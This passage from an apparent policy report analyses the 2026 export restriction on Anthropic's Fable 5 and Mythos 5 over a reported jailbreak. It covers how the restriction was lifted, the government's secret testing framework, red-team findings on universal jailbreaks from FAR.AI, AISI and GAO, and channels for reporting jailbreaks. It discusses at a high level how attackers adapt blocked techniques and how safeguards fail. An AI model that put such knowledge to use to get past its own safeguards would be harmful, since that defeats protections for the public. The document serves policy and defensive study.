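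The weight of this evidence depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what adversaries can already do. If a Chinese agency can get the same help from Kimi K2.7, leaving the jailbreak unfixed in Fable 5 adds little to the risk. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the government has never explained whether it restricts models for adding to adversaries' capabilities or simply for having a dangerous capability. Nearly every leading model could be restricted on the second ground.

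Export law is also poorly suited to dealing with jailbreaks because it applies only to foreigners. The order did not prohibit an American criminal from using Amazon's technique on Fable 5. Americans lost access only because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Lutnick did not tell Anthropic what to fix, whereas Malaysia's regulator told X and xAI which safeguards Grok lacked.

Sacks said the order was issued because Anthropic refused to act, and Kessler said it was issued because the model was too risky to spread. Both explanations can be true. The alleged risk was the legal basis, and the refusal may explain why officials stopped negotiating and used their powers that afternoon. But Kessler also told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process in the president's June executive order. That process is voluntary, and the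 Act does not allow BIS to require a licence because a company stays out of it.

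## How the restriction was lifted and what process followed

The restriction ended through negotiation, before any court had ruled on it. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic improved its safeguards and promised to work more closely with the government. Neither side published the standard that the safeguards had to meet, and officials kept the testing framework they completed in August confidential, so there is still no public rule on what the government will demand of a developer that disputes a jailbreak report.

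### The talks in Washington

According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick phoned Amodei on 12 June at President Trump's direction, told him the problem needed a fast solution and warned him that a letter was coming. Amodei called back that night after realising that the letter would force Anthropic to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If this account is right, the government wanted the models offline for everyone, although the order formally restricted only foreigners' access. That makes the order harder to defend as an export control.

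Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The next day they met Commerce Department officials and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, at the department, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, spoke several times with Lutnick and Cairncross that weekend. One of Axios' sources said Brown had the technical knowledge to go through the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists. The NSA, the Treasury and the White House science office also took part.

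David Sacks wrote that weekend that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved". But by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. One likely reason is the reported demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that such a standard is unattainable in practice and may be incompatible with having useful advanced models.

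By Thursday 18 June the two sides were working towards a more achievable goal. Politico reported that they were discussing a deal to restore access and develop a joint way to judge when a future jailbreak posed a serious danger. This approach assumed that people would keep finding jailbreaks and focused on how much harm each one could do. Anthropic had wanted to debate the degree of harm from the start, and it later published a draft severity scale.

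The government still insisted on a fix. According to the US official, Anthropic sent its engineers to prove that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the NSA told the company that the changes weren't good enough, so it made more. The heads of various agencies then gradually approved the result. Lifting the order therefore took the agreement of several agencies. S&P Global reported that the head of BIS had told Congress there was no interagency review before the order was imposed.

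Both sides had reasons to settle that had little to do with the jailbreak. Anthropic had lost its best product while preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. The government was also hurting its own agencies, including the NSA, which had been using Mythos 5 and lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. More than 80 cybersecurity executives had also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the government's change of position came from better safeguards.

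### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Lutnick had addressed the original order to Amodei, but he sent the letter of 26 June to Brown. In it, he wrote that he had found the safeguards appropriate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Both Anthropic and the partners, which were listed in an annex, could let their foreign employees use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios. Fable 5 stayed under the original controls.

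Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, thus came back first. This makes sense as a security measure, because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. But the improved classifier on Fable 5 can't explain the first release, because users of Mythos 5 didn't need Amazon's technique.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post on X, he based the decision on BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. The word "approve" is awkward for the administration because the president's 2 June executive order disclaimed any mandatory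 licensing or preclearance of AI models.

The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the three commitments by Anthropic named in Lutnick's letter. On the same day, Anthropic published its own list of four, which overlaps with the letter's list but does not match it.

| Subject | Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws | "Proactively detect and address security risks" | Quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, and share new safeguards so that the government can test them |
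| New models | Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards |
| Reporting | Inform the government of any malicious activity | Notify it of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share threat reports before publication |
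| Joint research | Not among the commitments | Dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power |
| Other developers | Not among the commitments | Work towards a shared, voluntary security and testing standard for the industry |

Lutnick's version is broader on the points that matter most in a dispute. He wrote of "any" malicious activity, which could include a huge number of minor cases for a product with hundreds of millions of users, while Anthropic promised to report what was significant. Under Anthropic's version, Anthropic decides what counts as significant, at least at first. The word "proactively" also makes the company responsible for looking for jailbreaks instead of waiting for someone like Amazon to report one.

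The biggest difference concerns future models. Anthropic offered to let officials test certain models before release, which leaves the release decision with the company. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would work with the government on "releases", which could mean the same thing or could give officials a say in the timing. Anthropic's offer is also more specific in other ways. The company promised research staff and computing power that are not among Lutnick's three commitments, and it described its list as a mix of existing work and new proposals.

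In return, the government dropped the licence requirement, but it did not admit the order was a mistake or promise to handle the next case differently. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Neither list has a deadline for fixing a jailbreak or says when Anthropic must withdraw a model. If the company again judged a reported jailbreak to be minor and left the model running, officials could call this a failure to "address security risks", and Anthropic could reply that there was no significant risk to address. The settlement therefore does not resolve the original disagreement, although Anthropic now has more to lose if it refuses to fix a jailbreak.

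### Evidence, testing and time

Anthropic already had Amazon's findings on 12 June, but officials gave it only verbal evidence. By 16 June, according to a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic had shown Katie Moussouris a written report that The Atlantic described as the White House's. Her description of it matches Amazon's tests, so it may have been Amazon's report. The US official told Axios that the government had also run its own tests, but gave no results. Outsiders can test Anthropic's argument about capability gain but have no comparable way to check the government's claim that the jailbreak was dangerous.

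CAISI and the NSA were independent of Anthropic but not of the government, and CAISI is part of the department that issued the order. If, as Anthropic says, CAISI thought even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see why it rejected the first round of changes. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted Anthropic to block this particular technique. If so, the final dispute was much narrower than the original alarm suggested. CAISI could clarify this by publishing a summary of its tests without describing the technique.

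The repair took at most 18 days, including at least one attempt that officials rejected. This was far longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic initially had, but well within the 45 days that CERT/CC normally gives software makers. Anthropic had an unusually strong incentive to hurry because its main product was offline. A developer whose model stayed available during the repair might take longer, so a regulator that allows this would probably need to set a deadline.

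There were also options between leaving both models running and switching both off. The 26 June arrangement, which made Mythos 5 available to listed organisations while Fable 5 stayed suspended, could probably have started much earlier, since many of Mythos 5's users were already vetted partners. Anthropic could also have temporarily widened Fable 5's safety margin, so that a weaker model handled more programming requests while engineers trained a better classifier. This would have annoyed programmers, but much less than losing the model. The published accounts of the 12 June calls do not describe either side proposing such a compromise.

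OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. The general release followed on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". Although OpenAI cooperated, officials still delayed its model for about two weeks, not much less than the 18 days Anthropic lost. Cooperation did get OpenAI a request instead of an order backed by criminal penalties, and it never had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

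The least clear part of the settlement is what counted as a successful fix. The only published measurement is Anthropic's 99% figure for blocking Amazon's technique, and no official has said that this was the target or how well the classifier had to handle variants. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Lutnick in September whether he trusted Amodei, he replied, "They've done what we asked," and said the company was "back on the right side". Other developers can learn from this that officials value cooperation, but not how good their safeguards have to be.

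### The August testing framework

The executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to work out its voluntary testing process, and they finished on 1 August. Three days later they presented the framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration said it did not plan to publish the framework.

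Three people familiar with the framework told Politico that it deals with cybersecurity risks and concentrates on the most capable models from American developers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that it exempts models whose weights anyone can download. Such models are still less capable than the best American ones, which is a reasonable ground for treating them differently for now. But the exemption will become harder to justify as they catch up, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards without a jailbreak.

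The executive order invites companies to give the government access up to 30 days before release. That would help officials find some jailbreaks earlier, but it might not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch. Amazon found its technique afterwards. A useful framework would also need to cover what happens when someone jailbreaks a model that officials have already tested. The public descriptions of the August framework do not address this.

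*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calling the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". He objected to regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. Its columnist argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the process mainly gives the government advance notice of new capabilities, and that officials have good reason to keep private what they learn about cyberattack and defence.

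That is a good argument for keeping test questions and results secret, since a developer could train its model to pass known questions, and attackers could learn which weaknesses to look for. It is a weaker argument for hiding which models the framework covers, how long a review may take and what a company can do if it disagrees with the result, because publishing those rules would not help an attacker.

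On 9 September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked President Trump to release the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, led the effort with Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the framework must be public and that officials should develop it transparently. According to The Next Web, the signatories also warned that secrecy favours the largest companies, because officials had shown the framework only to a selected group and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

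A day later the White House had still given no date for publication. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. The public might therefore never hear about it if a company refused to fix a flaw that officials found. Altman did disclose that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

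The White House also wants to review new American models before the British institute tests them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute is one of the few capable testers that belong to neither the developer nor the US government. It had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before anyone at Amazon reported a narrow one. If it has to wait for the US review, it will have less time to find such problems before release, and its independent opinion may come too late to help settle a dispute.

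### Proposals for a public process

Anthropic ended its announcement of 30 June by calling for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models, and for a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. Equal treatment would benefit Anthropic, which had just faced a restriction that its competitors had not. But the rules would also subject the company to more regulation, and a fixed procedure would protect any developer that falls out with an administration.

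In August a group of senators asked the administration what process and standards it uses to decide that a model is risky enough to restrict. They asked about models already in use as well as new releases, so an answer would apply to a jailbreak reported after launch. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) requests an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This format would suit jailbreak disputes because officials could publish the standard and keep the dangerous details secret.

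A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation, recommends that federally funded research centres, such as those run by the non-profit MITRE, act as outside assessors of the government's testing standards. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, publish criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access, since none currently exist. Public criteria would make it harder for officials to favour friendly companies when drawing up a list like the one attached to the letter of 26 June.

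The most ambitious of these plans is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper. It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies define AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would publish the levels within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, much as bank examiners work inside large banks, and would have full access to the companies' models. They would check whether the safeguards match the risk and protect the model from theft and misuse.

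Such a system would resolve several questions that the Fable 5 negotiation left open. Officials would have a published standard to cite when they asked for a fix, and an examiner who already knew the model could test a reported jailbreak within hours. A developer could still argue that a jailbreak was minor, but it would have to do so under a standard it had not written.

According to the paper's opening, companies that hide known risks will face consequences, but its detailed liability proposals are narrower because they appear in a section on military and intelligence uses of AI. Under these proposals, companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems could face civil liability and penalties for the resulting harm. A developer that left a serious jailbreak open without studying the report might well be reckless, but one that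 studied the report, measured the capability gain and found it negligible probably would not be, even if officials disagreed. The penalties also depend on harm, so they would not apply to a jailbreak that nobody has yet exploited, and the paper does not specify whether an examiner could order a company to withdraw a model in the meantime.

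## How completely a reported jailbreak can be fixed

A developer deserves less blame for refusing to fix a jailbreak if no fix exists. In June 2026 Anthropic did fix the one that Amazon had reported, at least in the narrowest sense of the word. But someone who demands a fix may want any of three results:

- The reported technique stops working.
- The model becomes as hard to jailbreak as the best-protected competing models.
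- Nobody can jailbreak the model at all.

Developers can usually block a reported jailbreak technique. Anthropic and OpenAI have protected their models much better than some rivals, so those rivals could do more. But no developer has shown that its model is impossible to jailbreak, and there are good reasons to doubt that one ever will.

### The classifier of June 2026

The classifier that Anthropic added for Fable 5's return on 1 July stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic does not say in its announcement how many more harmless coding requests the classifier flags, so readers can't weigh that drawback against the fix's benefit.

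Anthropic reports that CAISI praised the safeguards, but that praise also covered the version that Amazon's researchers had bypassed, so it is weak evidence about the fix.

Even with a 99% block rate against the reported technique, someone who keeps trying can get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic may suspend an account that repeatedly triggers the classifier. A high block rate therefore works best with monitoring that catches people who keep trying.

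A more serious limitation is that Anthropic already knew the technique when it trained the classifier, whereas an attacker can change the technique until it works again. FAR.AI's researchers adapted most of the public jailbreaks they collected for the *AI Security Leaderboard* instead of copying them, because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely. They expected the underlying ideas to keep working in a new form, and many did against two of the four leading models they compared.

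Anthropic could test how well the June classifier handles variants by giving the technique to testers who have not seen the training examples, letting them adapt it, and publishing how often they succeed. It would also need to publish the change in false positives, because a classifier could stop the technique every time by blocking every request to repair code.

### What the fix cost defenders

Katie Moussouris objected that any such fix would weaken defensive work. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Willison quotes her as saying that the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders is help them find flaws, fix them and test the fixes.

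The classifier passes the requests it blocks to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 can still do this work for the rest. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon, so programmers lose little when a bug is simple. They lose much more when a bug is so subtle that only Fable 5 would notice it. Moussouris was therefore right that blocking the technique would hurt some defensive work, although a more accurate classifier would hurt it less.

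The switch to Opus 4.8 also limits how much the fix hinders attackers. When the classifier blocks an attacker's request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and it can also find the simple flaws in Amazon's report unless its own safeguards prevent it. The classifier mainly helps by keeping attackers from finding flaws that only a more capable model can find. This is consistent with Anthropic's aims, since it does not intend to block all cybersecurity work on Fable 5.

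OpenAI made a similar tradeoff in July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on its earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards can inconvenience harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Since two leading developers have decided that stronger protection is worth some lost work, a developer that refuses a fix can't justify its refusal just by saying that fixes cause false positives. It would have to show that this particular fix would block an unusual amount of useful work, or that the jailbreak is too minor to justify the fix.

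### Matching the best-protected models

FAR.AI's comparison, published in July 2026, shows how much protection varies between companies. The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, most of them from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on all 72.

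FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in at least one field. This is stricter than the simple majority that Cunningham and colleagues require, but much looser than Clymer and colleagues' requirement that a jailbreak work on any question. The estimates below are of the average cost to an attacker of finding one universal jailbreak by random search with FAR.AI's tools. They come from the technical report and FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

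| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. Finding no successful attacks in 1,000 random attempts means only that they are probably rarer than about one in 300. The true cost could be much higher, or an attacker using a different method could succeed for less.

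The expert's attacks on the weaker models worked far more often than random ones. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. But the expert mostly exploited weak points that random search had already exposed. A developer could therefore find many of its worst gaps with a cheap automated search, and would find it hard to claim afterwards that it could not have known about them.

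FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already use defences against each class in their products. It based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a proposed industry-wide minimum, on those defences. This is good evidence that Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the maker of Grok, could protect their models better. But they may not be able to do so quickly, because FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

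Progress in one field also doesn't guarantee progress in others. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the expert found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. A regulator that asked only about the field in a jailbreak report could get a real improvement there and miss equally serious problems elsewhere.

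FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic introduced the new classifier, so the result does not show how the 12 June version would have performed. Testing also found no universal jailbreaks in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released earlier. This suggests that Fable 5's original safeguards would probably have done well too, and that Anthropic was already among the developers with the strongest safeguards when the government restricted its models.

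FAR.AI looked only for methods that unlock most of a field, so Amazon's technique would not have counted in this comparison even if it had worked every time. A model can therefore do as well as any competitor and still have narrow jailbreaks. The test also covered only chat conversations, not cases where a model uses tools to carry out a long task. FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, or whether they would help an attacker more than other sources would.

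The automated grading probably undercounted successful jailbreaks. People checked a sample of 600 attempts and found that it had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks but had counted only about 2% of the failures as successes. This is unlikely to change the ranking of the models, because the gap between them is so large.

### How long safeguards hold against experts

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, which it did not adjust to the model's responses. Skilled attackers make such adjustments, which work especially well against the best-protected models. The British AI Security Institute (AISI), which lets its experts develop new attacks, has had much more success against these models.

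AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one in the later model took more than seven hours and required the expert to develop a new attack. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

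In spring 2026 AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company. These jailbreaks also worked during long tasks such as searching for flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

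FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with AISI's results because AISI's experts could develop new attacks, while FAR.AI combined existing ones. Whether a test finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who the testers are, what methods they use, and how they define "universal". Automation may also make expert-level attacks easier to produce. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI deliberately excluded such attacks from its comparison.

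A few hours of expert work is a much higher barrier than ten minutes with a known trick, but it would not stop a foreign intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal group. Those hours also give the developer a chance to notice the attempt. These figures measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak in testing, not how long an attacker could use it before the developer closed the account.

AISI also found that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A developer therefore can't expect to fix jailbreaks just by releasing a more capable model.

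The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their makers. Its investigators posed as users and asked for help planning attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario involving explosives and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four chatbots' safeguards resisted at some point, for instance by refusing or removing information, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable.

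The report, which GAO published on 18 November, is weaker evidence about current models. The investigators used the consumer versions available that spring, including Claude 4 and the GPT-5 series, as Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) notes. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials to be statistically significant or to compare companies. GAO also had no control group without AI, so the tests don't show how much the chatbots added to an ordinary internet search. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one chatbot wrongly suggested a date on which no event was scheduled, and others gave inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

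OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. The newer model also refused the prompts behind the three original responses that OpenAI admitted fell short of its policies. This is useful evidence of improvement, but like Anthropic's 99% figure, it mostly shows how a system handles attacks its developer already knows about. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. A developer can't fairly be said to refuse to fix a problem if it hasn't been given enough information to reproduce it.

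Perfect resistance to jailbreaks may never be possible, in part because AI models cannot currently determine the motive behind a question, as GAO's Kevin Walsh said in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). An engineer protecting a substation and someone planning to attack it may need the same information. A model with only the conversation to go on has to refuse both or risk helping the attacker. Checking users' identities can help, but a trusted user may still lie or lose control of an account. An order to make a general-purpose model impossible to jailbreak would therefore probably force its developer to withdraw it or to block so much that many professionals could no longer use it.

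### How long a repair takes

Google has said that disclosure programmes are not the right way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) disputes this, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

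Both sides have an interest in the answer. If jailbreaks can be fixed quickly, Google has less reason not to accept reports through a dedicated programme. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers and campaigns for stronger safeguards, and Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

They may also have different tasks in mind. A developer can train a classifier on examples of one kind of attack fairly quickly. Building several layers of defense that also catch unfamiliar attacks takes much longer, as FAR.AI's own estimate of more than a year suggests. Google's statement convincingly describes that larger project, but it doesn't explain why a developer couldn't block a particular dangerous technique in the meantime.

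The June repair supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's point about speed, because Anthropic needed at most 18 days to block Amazon's technique. OpenAI likewise says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds a countermeasure and tests again.

The claim that a few examples are enough to fix a whole class of jailbreaks has less support. AISI expected more testing to uncover similar jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 even after OpenAI's repairs, which suggests that the repairs did not reliably fix the whole class. In the PatchBench experiments on small models, the repairs also failed to block some variants.

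How long a repair takes also depends on how many false positives the developer will accept. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A developer can do the same after a jailbreak report by blocking a wide range of requests and narrowing the block later.

Anthropic has said that it will start deploying preliminary countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It can also widen the safety margin of its existing classifiers. A wider margin won't stop some jailbreaks, which evade the classifier completely, but a developer without a precise fix can often use it as a crude one. A regulator could ask for the crude fix within days and allow several weeks for a better one.

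## How developers receive jailbreak reports and rate their severity

A developer can't start fixing a reported jailbreak until someone who can act on the report reads it. In 2026, most leading developers gave outside researchers no dependable way to report jailbreaks. When a developer receives a report, it usually decides alone how serious the jailbreak is. Since the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and an industry group have each published a scale for rating severity.

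### Where researchers can send a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave examined the leading developers' reporting channels in August 2026 and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had channels specifically for jailbreaks. Most of these channels require researchers to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep certain information secret.

| Developer | Does it accept jailbreak reports? | Secrecy terms | What the researcher can expect |
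|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Yes, from researchers it has accepted | NDA, which still applies after a fix | A grade based on unpublished criteria |
| Anthropic (cyberattacks, Fable 5 only) | Yes, from anyone | No NDA; researchers coordinate the publication date with Anthropic | A review, but no payment |
| OpenAI (the same four kinds of weapons) | Yes, from researchers it has accepted | NDA on all findings and communications | A grade based on unpublished criteria |
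| Google | Not in its vulnerability programme; users can leave feedback in the product | No special terms | No promise of action |
| Meta | Not in its vulnerability programme | No special terms | No dedicated process |
| SpaceXAI | Not in its bounty programme, which refers researchers to a safety email address | No special terms | An automated reply, in one reported case |

OpenAI's general bug bounty for ChatGPT still excluded jailbreaks in July, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026).

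Some secrecy is necessary, because a working method for getting weapons instructions is dangerous until the developer blocks it. But the NDAs in the weapons programmes have no end date, and they don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. They also keep findings from governments. US officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive, but a researcher bound by one of these NDAs would have needed the developer's consent to tell them. If the developer dismissed the report, a regulator might never hear of it.

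Researchers who won't sign have few good options. Trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks most developers' usage rules, and the legal protection companies offer well-meaning security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Many publish their findings on X instead, which alerts attackers and the developer at the same time.

Having connections at AI companies helps researchers only a little. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that even when Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, reports a jailbreak, companies listen but dispute its severity, set their own repair schedules and do not guarantee that they will act.

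Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's two in-product channels. One, a "thumbs-down" button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", produces no acknowledgement. The other, a form for reporting illegal content, carries a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Both are for complaints about a particular answer and have no place to describe the jailbreak method, which Google would need to know to block it.

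Google and SpaceXAI could probably benefit most from outside reports. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that, across all its tests, FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 448 in SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and none in the Anthropic and OpenAI models. This difference makes it harder to defend excluding jailbreaks from a reporting programme. It doesn't show that such programmes make models safer, since a company that invests heavily in safeguards is also more likely to pay people to test them.

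### The October 2025 report to xAI

Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, in October 2025. By his account, he wrote to the company's safety address and attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a massively destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

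Only Barton-Cooper has described this exchange, and he campaigns for better reporting channels. The lack of a personal reply doesn't prove that xAI did nothing, since staff may have read the email and quietly blocked the technique. If they did, FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 show that the fix was not enough to protect later models.

A regulator would struggle to tell whether xAI had refused anything in this case. The company may have ignored the report, judged it unimportant or accepted the risk, and the person who sent it can't tell which. Officials need evidence that a developer received a report and made a decision before they can hold it responsible for a refusal. Malaysia's regulator obtained such evidence about Grok by sending formal notices to X and xAI, and they replied within days.

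### Why a developer might not want a record

Developers can also benefit legally from not responding to a report. Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, which is easier if the developer knew about the danger. If an engineer confirmed by email that a jailbreak produces usable weapons instructions, and the company then left it open for six months, that email would help a victim's lawyer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of such lawsuits could deter developers from documenting risks, since a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

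The evidence that developers behave this way is indirect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused with advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI later backed away from it after public criticism. OpenAI evidently cared about liability, but this doesn't show it left any report unanswered for that reason. An overworked safety team would explain an automated reply equally well.

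Ignoring reports is also legally risky. When the FTC accused ASUS of failing to secure its routers, it alleged, among other things, that the company had no adequate process for handling outside reports. A law could strengthen the incentive to respond by requiring developers to log and answer every report of a serious jailbreak, so that a missing record would count against them.

### Open reporting and a proposed clearinghouse

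Anthropic launched its open programme for cyber jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned in July 2026. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the programme runs on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive reports from security researchers. Researchers can report the same jailbreak to other affected developers, and can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. These terms resemble the coordinated disclosure that is normal for software flaws.

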